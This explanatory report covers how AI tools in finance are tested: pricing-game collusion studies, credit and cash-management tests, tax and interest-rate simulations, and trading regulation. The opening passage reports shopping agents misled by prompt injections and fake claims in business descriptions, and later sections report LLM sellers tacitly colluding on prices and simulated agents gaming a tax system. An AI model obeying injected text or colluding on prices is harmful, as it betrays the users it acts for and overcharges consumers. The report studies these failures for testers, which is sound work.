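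The researchers also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The most aggressive descriptions contained prompt injections, which are text written to look like instructions to the AI. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent all their payments to businesses that used them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted, though a fake emergency alert about competitors had some effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the false claims, but in some settings it accepted the first proposal every time.

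These models are more than a year old, and nothing in the market carries over from one transaction to the next, so a restaurant that cheats never loses repeat customers and an honest one can't learn that it needs to reply faster.

### A pricing game for two sellers

Tests of price-setting tools usually use a repeated pricing game, which economists call repeated Bertrand competition. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Each round has four steps:

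1. Each tool receives the prices of earlier rounds, its own sales and profits, and any notes it has written to itself.
2. Both tools set a price at the same time, without communicating.
3. A formula divides the customers between the two sellers and a third group that buys nothing.
4. Each tool sees both prices and its own results, and the next round begins.

In the most common version, firm i's sales are

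**qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))**

where pᵢ is its price and the sum covers all sellers, including firm i. Two prices serve as reference points. At the competitive price of $1.47, neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, and each earns 22.29. At the monopoly price of $1.92, which one owner of both firms would choose, each earns 33.75. The normalised profit gain shows where a result lies between the two:

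**gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026), two sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of 27.19 each, compared with 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. The sellers therefore captured 43% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring ((27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43).

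It isn't obvious why a seller would keep its price high. If both firms charge $1.92, one of them can cut its price to $1.66 and raise its profit for that round to about 41.2, while the other's profit drops to about 20. But suppose the other firm responds by charging the competitive price forever. The firm that cut its price gains about 7 once and then loses about 11 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at δ times that of the round before, it should keep the high price when

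**δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39**

Fairly patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### From Q-learning to language models

In Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), Q-learning programs learned to charge high prices in a repeated pricing game. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated for several rounds, less strongly each time. Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, because training them is slow and costly, and because competitors could exploit them.

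Fish and colleagues replaced the programs with LLMs, which need no training in the game. They had GPT-4 play 42 runs of 300 rounds, half with each of two prompts that set the goal of the highest long-run profit. When the prompt also warned against actions that undermine profitability, the sellers earned close to the monopoly profit. When it instead mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, the average profit was 28.6, a gain of 0.55. GPT-4 had that information under either prompt, so the emphasis seems to have mattered more than the information.

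To find out why prices stayed high, researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. What the agents wrote in their notes about price wars therefore affected their prices.

However, the agents retaliated only weakly in practice. Even with the prompt that produced higher prices, an agent lowered its price by an average of only about 1 cent in the round after its rival made a 10-cent cut. If agents respond to large cuts in the same proportion, the demand formula implies that undercutting them would increase profit even after they retaliated. In that case, each agent may be keeping its price high to avoid a price war that the other wouldn't start.

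The GPT-5.2 results also show why testers should report prices as well as profits: prices can be very high even when the profit gain is low. The average price ($1.79) was above the median ($1.72), but the average profit was below its median. A few runs probably ended above the monopoly price, where sellers lose so many customers that their profits fall.

Asking a tool how it would behave is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

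### Different sellers, and more of them

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They used a version of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 and ran each setting ten times. Their prompts made an agent patient by setting its discount factor, δ, to 0.95, or impatient by setting it to 0.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
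|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| Two impatient LLMs | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One sees the other's past prices, one doesn't | 7% |
| LLM and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| LLM and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |

The result for two impatient sellers is good evidence that these LLMs' high prices depend on how they value the future. If they had overcharged simply because they couldn't find the competitive price, the impatient ones would probably have overcharged too. A vaguer instruction may not lower prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, its average price hardly changed.

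Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare all of these with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as more sellers enter. The demand formula gives the reference prices for each market:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Published increase | Corrected increase |
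|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Competition still brings prices down once there are more than three sellers, but by less than the published figures suggest. In the runs with five sellers, the sellers never settled on similar prices, so the published figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round. The other runs ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so we don't know how long those prices would have lasted.

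*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market, using the cheapest models from four companies. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT's sellers had no gain, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Profits can evidently depend heavily on the choice of model, even with four sellers.

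Mixing models did not reliably lower the gain. Only the market with one seller from each company had a significantly lower gain than the average market of identical sellers. Gemini usually opened with the highest price, and markets that included it had higher gains than the single-model markets of the models involved. But Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. A firm that tested Gemini only against other copies of Gemini would overestimate its profits in a mixed market.

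### The same model in a different set-up

The way a firm connects an LLM to its pricing system can matter as much as the choice of model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. LLMs kept prices well above that level when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round.

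In another set-up, each LLM received only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, gave a probability for each possible price. A program drew prices from these probabilities until the next decision. When two sellers used this set-up, their prices moved towards the competitive price. A firm might choose it simply because it needs fewer LLM calls, without realising that it also affects competition.

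### Securities traders who hold back

Traders in a securities market can also earn more by competing less. In a simplified example, two speculators know that a share is worth £10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1. If each places the most profitable order given the other's, each buys about 3,333 shares and earns about £11,100. If each buys only 2,500, each earns £12,500. The price then ends £5 below the share's value instead of £3.33, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth.

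*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that reinforcement-learning programs can sustain extra profits without agreement, communication or intent. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 trading model, with Q-learning programs as the informed traders.

Dou and colleagues identify two causes. In some markets, the programs hold back because they have learned to retaliate. A program treats a large price move as a sign that another has traded heavily, and trades heavily in response. This happens when there is little random trading to obscure what the speculators did and many other investors pay little attention to information.

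In other markets, the programs have stopped trading heavily after a few unlucky losses, much as the Q-learning investors withdrew from a healthy fund. Testing only for retaliation would miss this behavior.

### Collusion or an artefact?

In the column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to calling such behaviour collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the researchers deny that there was one. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, to include any learning algorithm that produces prices above the competitive level without a human having designed it to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning. Whatever the behaviour is called, testers need to know what keeps prices high, because that affects whether they would stay high under other conditions.

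For learning programs, the high prices may be an artefact of training. Lee cites work by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin showing that programs can get stuck at high prices because they try too few alternatives. Other researchers blame the learning rule. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, including each with itself, for ten million rounds. In 25 of the pairings, prices ended near the competitive level. But in markets where neither program used the other's prices to learn, prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to reach that level. A tester who stopped after 100,000 rounds might have mistaken slow learning for collusion.

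Slow learning can still harm customers. At one price change an hour, 600,000 rounds would take 68 years. The objection about long training doesn't apply to LLMs, which reached high prices within 300 rounds. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee weaken the argument that high prices require identical sellers or only two competitors. These experiments don't show that retaliation is what keeps prices high, and Gemini's weak response to undercutting suggests that it isn't always the reason.

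### What testers should vary

The most direct check is to wait until prices have settled, force one seller to cut its price for a round, and compare the following rounds with runs without the cut. If the other sellers cut their prices and later raise them again, they are probably retaliating. If they don't respond, something other than retaliation is keeping prices high.

Testers should also run the tool as the only seller in the market. Fish and colleagues did this with five models before their main experiment, and only GPT-4 found the best price. A tool that can't find it may charge too much because it is bad at pricing, which calls for a different remedy. Telling the tool to care only about the current round is another useful control.

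Testers should also change the number of sellers, recalculating both reference prices each time, and include competitors that use other models or a simple program that always undercuts by a cent. They should reword the prompt, hide the competitors' prices and change how often the tool sets its own. Runs should start from both high and low prices and last long enough to show whether the results converge.

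A high profit gain in one of these markets shows only that the tool can keep prices high under those conditions. A low gain among copies of the tool doesn't rule out high prices against other competitors, because a competitor like Gemini may raise the price and the tool may follow.

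## How are tools for lending, cash management and public policy tested?

The effects of a tax change or a bad loan can take years to appear, so testers of lending and policy tools have to simulate how people work, spend and repay debts over long periods. The testers' assumptions about those people can determine the result.

### A credit model in a recession

A credit model estimates an applicant's probability of default from inputs such as income, debts and past payments. A recession changes the inputs by lowering incomes. It can also change how the inputs relate to default, because someone with the same income and debts is more likely to default when a lost job takes longer to replace.

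Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. According to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), it is fairly harmless in principle because the model doesn't have to change. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the same model can give unreliable probabilities.

Suppose a lender has 3,000 applicants in three equal groups, each asking for £10,000. It earns £600 if a borrower repays and loses £5,000 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even at a default probability of 600 / 5,600, or 10.7%. Its AI tool approves everyone below that level. A recession then triples the default rate in every group:

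| Group | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Predicted profit per loan | Actual profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 1% | 3% | £544 | £432 |
| Middle | 3% | 9% | £432 | £96 |
| Riskiest | 8% | 24% | £152 | −£744 |
| All | 4% | 12% | £376 | −£72 |

The model still ranks the groups correctly. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a random defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a random borrower who repaid, with ties counted as half. This measure would be 0.70 if the predictions were right, and it is 0.72 in the recession. A tester who looked only at this measure would miss that the lender loses £216,000 instead of earning £1.13 million. With accurate probabilities, the tool would have refused the riskiest group and earned £528,000. Testers therefore need to compare predicted and simulated default rates within each group.

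The right correction to a lender's default predictions depends on how the recession affects different borrowers. A lender that expects an overall default rate of 12% could triple all the predictions. But if many of the safest borrowers work in hotels and the hotels close, tripling their predicted risk won't be enough, and the model will still wrongly rank them as safer than other borrowers.

During the 2020 pandemic, US unemployment rose from under 4% to nearly 15% within two months, but governments paid income support and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. A model that had learned from earlier recessions how unemployment leads to default would have predicted far too many defaults. Testers can simulate the same recession with and without this help to see how much the tool's decisions depend on it.

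With real loans, testers see whether a borrower defaulted but never the true probability. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) gets around this by inventing companies that default according to a known rule, which is that a company defaults when

**cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due**

where R is a residual that covers everything else. The model sees the company's sector, the phase of the business cycle and up to eight facts about the company. In a contraction, companies that depend on a few customers lose more cash, and how much more depends on the sector. Harder versions hide the cash buffer, and then the principal due as well. This design tests whether a model understands that the same fact can mean something different in a recession. However, the model always knows which phase of the cycle it is in, while real lenders may realise only months later that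 a recession has begun.

### How approvals affect defaults

A lending tool's decisions determine which loans the lender holds when a recession arrives. In *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk*, Muller, Botha and Beyers (2026) write that most stress tests ignore this and assume a fixed set of loans. Their simulation adds new loans every month, each with its own amount, term and interest rate. Each loan is up to date, behind on payments, settled or written off, and has a set probability of moving from one state to another each month. A recession changes these probabilities and the simulation's other settings.

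Muller and colleagues calculate default rates and losses from the simulated payments, so the two move together. Lenders often recover less from each default in a recession. If defaults rise from 4% to 12% of loans and the loss on each rises from 50% to 65% of the amount lent, total losses grow to 3.9 times their original level. A test that changed only the default rate would show them tripling.

The study used simulated loans and had no AI tool choosing the borrowers. With a tool in the loop, each month of a test could go like this:

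1. The simulator creates applicants whose jobs and incomes follow the scenario.
2. The tool approves or refuses them, using only the data it would have in practice.
3. The simulator follows the approved loans, and also works out whether the refused applicants would have repaid.
4. New defaults and missed payments enter the data that the tool receives the next month.

Real lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In a simulation, testers can count how many good borrowers the tool turned away, although the count depends on the simulator's assumptions.

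Refusals can also cause defaults. Take a company that generates £40,000 in cash, holds another £20,000, and owes £30,000 in debt service and £50,000 in principal. It is £20,000 short, but it survives if a lender refinances £30,000 of its debt. If the tool rejects the refinancing because of the recession, the company defaults, and the default looks like evidence that the tool was right. Another lender might have refinanced the debt, but probably not if it uses the same tool, so testers should also simulate several lenders that share one tool.

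### A language model as a bank's cash manager

Banks settle large payments through systems that transfer the money immediately and in full. A bank can set aside plenty of cash for this at the start of the day, which is expensive, or wait for other banks' payments to arrive and use that money, which may delay its own. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could handle this trade-off. They described three situations and ran each prompt ten times:

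| Situation | Usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may follow in the next period. | Delay both payments | 10 |
| The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send only the $1 payment | 9 |
| The bank must decide how much cash to set aside, at a cost of 1.5%. It has $5 to pay now and a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. | Set aside $5 | 8 |

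The model was more cautious in the runs that differed. Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose LLMs could automate routine cash management. The model's answers were consistent, but some of its reasoning was poor.

In the second situation, the model planned to send the $1 payment and hold the $2 payment until the incoming $2 arrived. After all three transfers, the bank would have $9, too little for the urgent payment. It could have kept $10 by waiting for the incoming $2 and then sending only the $2 payment. The researchers also say the decision was not fully optimal.

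In the third situation, the model considered the chance that both incoming payments would fail and the bank would have to borrow. It put this at 0.045%, when the correct figure is 0.009%. More importantly, one failed payment is enough to leave the bank short if the urgent payment arrives. The chance of a shortfall is

**0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%**

which is 40 times the model's figure. Setting aside $5 was still a sensible choice, because another $5 would cost 7.5 cents and a shortfall would be fairly cheap. But if a shortfall cost $10, the expected loss would be 18 cents and the bank should set aside more. With the model's probability, the expected loss would appear to be less than half a cent. A test that recorded only the final answer would miss this error.

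The researchers also varied the chance of the urgent payment in the first situation. The model delayed the two small payments in all ten runs at every probability tested from 50% down to 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1%. The researchers call this a clear precautionary motive. Whether it is sensible depends on the cost of delay, which the prompt doesn't give. At the costs in the third situation (1% for an ordinary payment and 1.5% for an urgent one), delaying the $2 of small payments would cost 2 cents, and delaying the $10 urgent payment would cost 15 cents. Holding back the small payments would then make sense only if the chance of the urgent payment were above about 13%.

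In another trial, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in a multiple-choice form about similar situations without help. It tended to ask for human intervention when a payment looked suspicious. One example on the form was a series of $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million.

These experiments are closer to a benchmark than to a stress test, because the model's answer never changes the bank's next situation. They also involve only one AI agent, which considers only its own bank's costs. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge this and warn that similar tools could all act the same way at once, and that an AI agent may do badly in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

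The 99% chance of receiving money is the assumption most likely to fail in a crisis. When one bank delays a payment, another bank has to wait for that money, so if every bank uses a tool that holds payments back, less money arrives. If the chance of each incoming payment fell to 50%, the chance of a shortfall in the third situation would rise from 1.8% to 67.5%. The researchers suggest putting many AI agents into a full simulation of a payment system, which would show whether the agents bring the system to a standstill.

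### Taxes and the Lucas critique

Governments have a similar problem when they use past data to predict the effect of a new policy. Suppose 1,000 consultants each earn £100,000 and pay 40% of it in tax, which raises £40 million. If nothing else changed, a 50% rate would raise £50 million. But if the consultants responded by working less and their earnings fell by 15%, the higher rate would raise only £42.5 million.

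People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship fitted to past data can fail just when a government relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas published the general form of this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. It is a reason to test a policy tool in a simulated economy where people can adapt.

*The AI Economist* (2020) was an early attempt to test tax policy in simulation. Simulated workers use reinforcement learning to learn how best to earn a living under the current taxes. A planner, trained the same way, sets the rate for each income bracket. Higher taxes can make incomes more equal but discourage work, so the planner has to balance equality against productivity. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve, so the researchers trained the workers with random taxes before adding the planner.

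A standard comparison for such a planner is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate at a given income:

**rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)**

Here G is the weight society gives to people above that income, a describes how quickly high incomes become rare, and e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. With G = 0.2, a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, the best rate is 68%. If e doubles to 0.5, the best rate falls to 52%.

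In a simple one-step economy, the planner's taxes matched the formula to within statistical noise, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that the planner outperformed the baselines in more complex economies, where there was no such solution to check against, even though the workers learned to game the tax system. The match in the simple case shows that the training method works, but it provides little evidence about real taxpayers. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for actual use.

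### Workers and planners played by an LLM

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used an LLM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to simulate both the workers and the tax planner. Each of the 100 workers has a skill level drawn from US census data and a written personality, and chooses how many hours to work. After each tax year of 128 steps, the planner receives data on how incomes and welfare have changed and can adjust each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The simulation divides the tax revenue equally among the workers.

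With the seven US tax brackets, the LLM planner's schedule raised the researchers' measure of welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates, while a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The Saez approach also did better in a simpler version with three brackets. The paper's abstract says the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but these results show the reverse. The researchers found the better schedules by searching near the planner's own solution, so the planner had missed an improvement that required only a small change.

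Much of the 93% gain may come from simulated workers approving of the new tax rates, not from higher incomes or shorter hours. In this version, an LLM judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax system, and a tax rate one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes halves that worker's welfare. Making such workers satisfied therefore doubles their welfare.

### Do adaptive agents answer the Lucas critique?

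Both simulations partly address this problem. Workers reconsider their choices after every tax change, so the planner can't assume that they will keep earning what they earned before. But instead of assuming that behaviour stays the same, the designer has to assume what the workers can do and what they want.

In LLM Economist, workers can change only their hours and can't hide income, move abroad, retrain or turn their wages into company profits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the same criticism of the AI Economist, whose apparent advantage depends on people responding only in the ways the model allows. In the example with the consultants, a simulation that allowed only shorter hours might predict revenue of £42.5 million. If some consultants could also move their income into companies taxed at 25%, actual revenue might be lower than it was before the increase.

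The written personalities contain assumptions too. One entrepreneur's description includes the sentence "For you, higher taxes feel like a punishment for success." In a sample of the LLM's reasoning, an entrepreneur is satisfied with the tax system because he keeps at least 65 cents of his next dollar and pays less than 25% overall. If real entrepreneurs have different limits, a different tax schedule may be best.

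Karten and colleagues also let workers vote each year on who should be the planner. They argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can develop with the economy. However, the critique is about whether the model predicts people's responses correctly, and electing a new planner doesn't make the simulated workers any more like real ones. Voting did produce some recognisable politics, as in a society of three where two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

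Testers can measure how much the results depend on these choices by changing them and checking whether the tool's policy still beats the baseline. For example, they can give the simulated workers a new option, such as hiding income, or rewrite their personalities, or use another LLM. They can also check the simulation's calibration by testing whether the simulated workers respond to a past tax reform as real workers did.

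### Simulated interest-rate committees

In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the central bank's main interest rate. *MiniFed* (2024) used LLMs to play the committee's members and recreate their meetings. In Hou, Rao and colleagues' *FedSight AI* (2025), simulated members study economic data, debate and vote. Their decisions matched the real ones at 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%).

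A much larger test appears in Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*. Twelve LLM agents, each based on a real committee member, receive the economic data available at the time, discuss it and vote. The researchers ran this for 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026 and compared the results with simpler methods:

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a rate change |
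|---|---|---|
| LLM committee with discussion | 0.083 points | 0.128 points |
| Same opinions, combined by a voting formula | 0.075 points | 0.136 points |
| Assuming no change | 0.126 points | 0.370 points |
| Taylor rule, a standard formula for interest rates | 0.396 points | 0.350 points |

The errors are in percentage points. Discussion didn't improve the forecasts, although dissent rose by about 40% when the researchers removed parts of the discussion. Memory is a concern because the model could recall 97% of the rate changes when asked directly. But the average error was similar, at 0.091 points, for the 22 meetings after its training data ended. The first two forecasts made in advance pointed to a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Fed left rates unchanged at both meetings. A later version of the system gets both right, but the researchers knew the outcomes by then.

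Kazinnik and Sinclair then ran an experiment in which the President demanded that the committee set the rate one percentage point lower. When the simulated chair secretly gave in, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision hardly changed. When all the members knew about the demand, the rate fell by about 0.1 points. Replacing four of the 12 members had a much larger effect in a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation. After four meetings, the rate was 1.68 points higher when the new members favoured high rates than when they favoured low ones.

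These results depend heavily on how the researchers build the agents. In another experiment, an oil shock raised the simulated rate by 0.04 or 0.12 points, depending on the chair. A simpler version of the system, used in earlier drafts, produced a response about ten times as large. In that version, the simulated new chair, Kevin Warsh, favoured rate cuts, but he favoured no change when the LLM was given a more detailed description of him.

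The simulated economy also doesn't react to the committee. In the historical test, every meeting starts from the real data, regardless of what the agents decided at the previous one. In the experiment with replacement members, both committees see the same inflation and unemployment even as their interest rates move 1.68 percentage points apart. Higher rates would normally slow the economy and give the committee a reason to stop raising them. The system can test how a committee reaches a decision, but testing whether the decision is good would require simulated households and firms that change their spending, hiring and prices in response.

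### How the measure of welfare decides who passes

A tool scores well on a forecasting test by matching the Fed, even when the Fed is wrong. During the rapid rate rises of 2022, the simulated committee repeatedly chose increases of about half a percentage point when the Fed chose three-quarters. The test counts these as errors whether or not smaller increases would have been better for the economy. To judge the policy itself, testers need a measure of what it should achieve.

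For interest rates, a simple measure adds up the squared distances of inflation and unemployment from their targets:

**loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (unemployment − 4.5)²**

The number λ sets how much unemployment matters compared with inflation, and changing it alone can reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose tool A ends a simulated crisis with 4% inflation and 4.5% unemployment, while tool B ends the same crisis with 2.5% inflation and 7% unemployment. If λ is 1, A has the lower loss, at 4 compared with 6.5 for B. If λ is 0.25, A's loss is still 4 but B's falls to 1.8, so B has the lower loss.

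For taxes, the choice is mainly how to weigh rich and poor. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's welfare by their pre-tax income, so a worker earning $20,000 counts ten times as much as one earning $200,000. A policy that raises the first worker's welfare by 1 unit and lowers the second's by 5 would fail if everyone counted equally, but it passes on this measure because the weighted gain is twice the weighted loss.

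Dividing by current income can also make the total rise when a worker becomes worse off. A worker with a welfare of 10 and an income of 40 adds 0.25 to the total. If higher taxes lead that worker to work less, and income falls to 20 and welfare to 8, the worker adds 0.4. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the published run, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this, but a more capable one might. Testers can prevent this by fixing each worker's weight before the policy changes.

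## What do regulators require and test?

Regulators require firms to test some automated tools, help firms test others in supervised trials, and simulate shocks to the whole financial system. News about "AI stress tests" can refer to any of these. Firms' own tests and supervised trials usually examine one tool at a time, so they can't show whether many tools together would deepen a crisis.

### European rules for trading algorithms

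The most detailed testing rules cover algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides what orders to send or how to carry them out. The European Union's rules, in a regulation called RTS 6, took effect in January 2018, and Britain kept them when it left the EU. They apply to trading algorithms with or without AI.

Before a firm uses a new algorithm or substantially changes an old one, it must check that the algorithm does nothing unintended and complies with the law and the exchange's rules. The algorithm must also keep working in a stressed market without making the market more disorderly. The firm must run most of these tests in an environment separate from its live systems. It then releases the algorithm under preset limits, for example on the number and value of its orders.

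RTS 6 also requires a stress test every year, but it mainly tests capacity. The firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the past six months. An LLM that sells everything after a fake headline could easily pass, because selling a whole position may take only one message.

The requirement not to add to market disorder is more relevant to AI tools, but the regulation lets each firm choose how to test for this. A firm could use a simulated market with other traders, or it could replay old prices, which would hide most of the harm its algorithm might do to others.

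Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. It doesn't reverse completed trades, and an AI agent still running might resend the cancelled orders. Testers should therefore check that the function stops the agent as well as cancelling its orders.

The testing rules exclude algorithms that only recommend trades for people to carry out by hand. An LLM that advises a human dealer can fall outside them even if the dealer follows nearly all its advice.

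### Knight Capital's missing update

In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it exceeds credit or capital limits, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. Brokers must review these controls every year. The rule doesn't require anyone to simulate a trading strategy, and the SEC's first case under it involved a failure that such a simulation would probably have missed.

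On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had written new code to handle customers' orders in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a marker that switches on a function) that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers that needed it, and nobody checked the work.

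When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent small orders to fill each customer's larger one. A counter should have stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting it with Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 shares.

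Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

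A simulation of Knight's new code would have shown it working correctly, because the fault lay on a server that didn't have the new code. An AI tool could fail the same way if one server kept an old prompt, or if a supplier replaced the model after the test. Firms therefore need to check that every live copy matches the version they tested. An automatic position limit would have reduced Knight's loss whatever the cause. Rehearsing the shutdown might also have helped, since the staff's first remedy made things worse.

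### Guidance on models

Banks' lending and cash tools usually fall under guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that people misuse. In 2023 the Bank of England issued principles that ask banks to classify models by risk, have people who didn't build a model check it, and monitor it in use. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), an April letter from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the principles as neutral about technology but written with AI in mind. In October 2025 the Bank's supervisors discussed with large firms how to apply the principles to AI, including how to validate a model independently and explain its results. The letter says the Bank intended to build on the principles during 2026.

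The Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued similar guidance in 2011. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to change a model. It also asked banks to test models on a wide range of inputs to find where they become unreliable. Simulating a recession is one way to do this for a lending tool. But such guidance mainly covers a bank's own models, so a validator could approve a credit tool without asking how many competitors use it.

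The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants "more extensive model testing" before and after AI models are released, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that he also wants more international cooperation on such tests, especially with China. Model testing would give banks useful information about the models they buy but wouldn't replace tests of the finished tool.

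### Testing with the regulator's help

The FCA offers help at two stages. Its Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power, data and software for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to try a tool in real use. Its first participants, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the pension provider Scottish Widows. Legal 500 reports that applications to the FCA's AI Lab and the sandbox rose by roughly 50% in a year.

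In October 2026 the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice from firms' testing that year. The examples emphasise stress tests, plans for failure, good outcomes for customers and clear responsibility. Firms should decide who is accountable for a tool before they use it, and senior managers should answer for it personally.

The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports may be as useful to testers as the advice. For example, a report that an agent nearly paid the wrong company a million pounds would give other firms a realistic scenario to test.

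Hong Kong's central banking institution, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, started a similar sandbox for generative AI in 2024. Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, provides the computing power. The first round covered 15 proposed uses from 10 banks, and the second covered 27 from 20 banks. The uses included risk management, fraud detection and customer service. The programme is closer to the Supercharged Sandbox than to AI Live Testing, because banks try their tools in a controlled setting. It is mainly for banks, while the FCA's schemes include other financial firms and start-ups.

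These schemes give a regulator an early look at tools from many firms. The regulator could put several of these tools into one simulated market and impose a shock. The firms would have to agree, and they would probably worry about revealing their strategies to competitors.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

British politicians have asked for tests that go beyond individual firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons' Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee said both regulators must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

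Breeden rejected the criticism in her letter of 1 April. She wrote that the Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and was adding AI scenarios to tests of cyber security and operations. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when the agents might herd and make a crisis worse.

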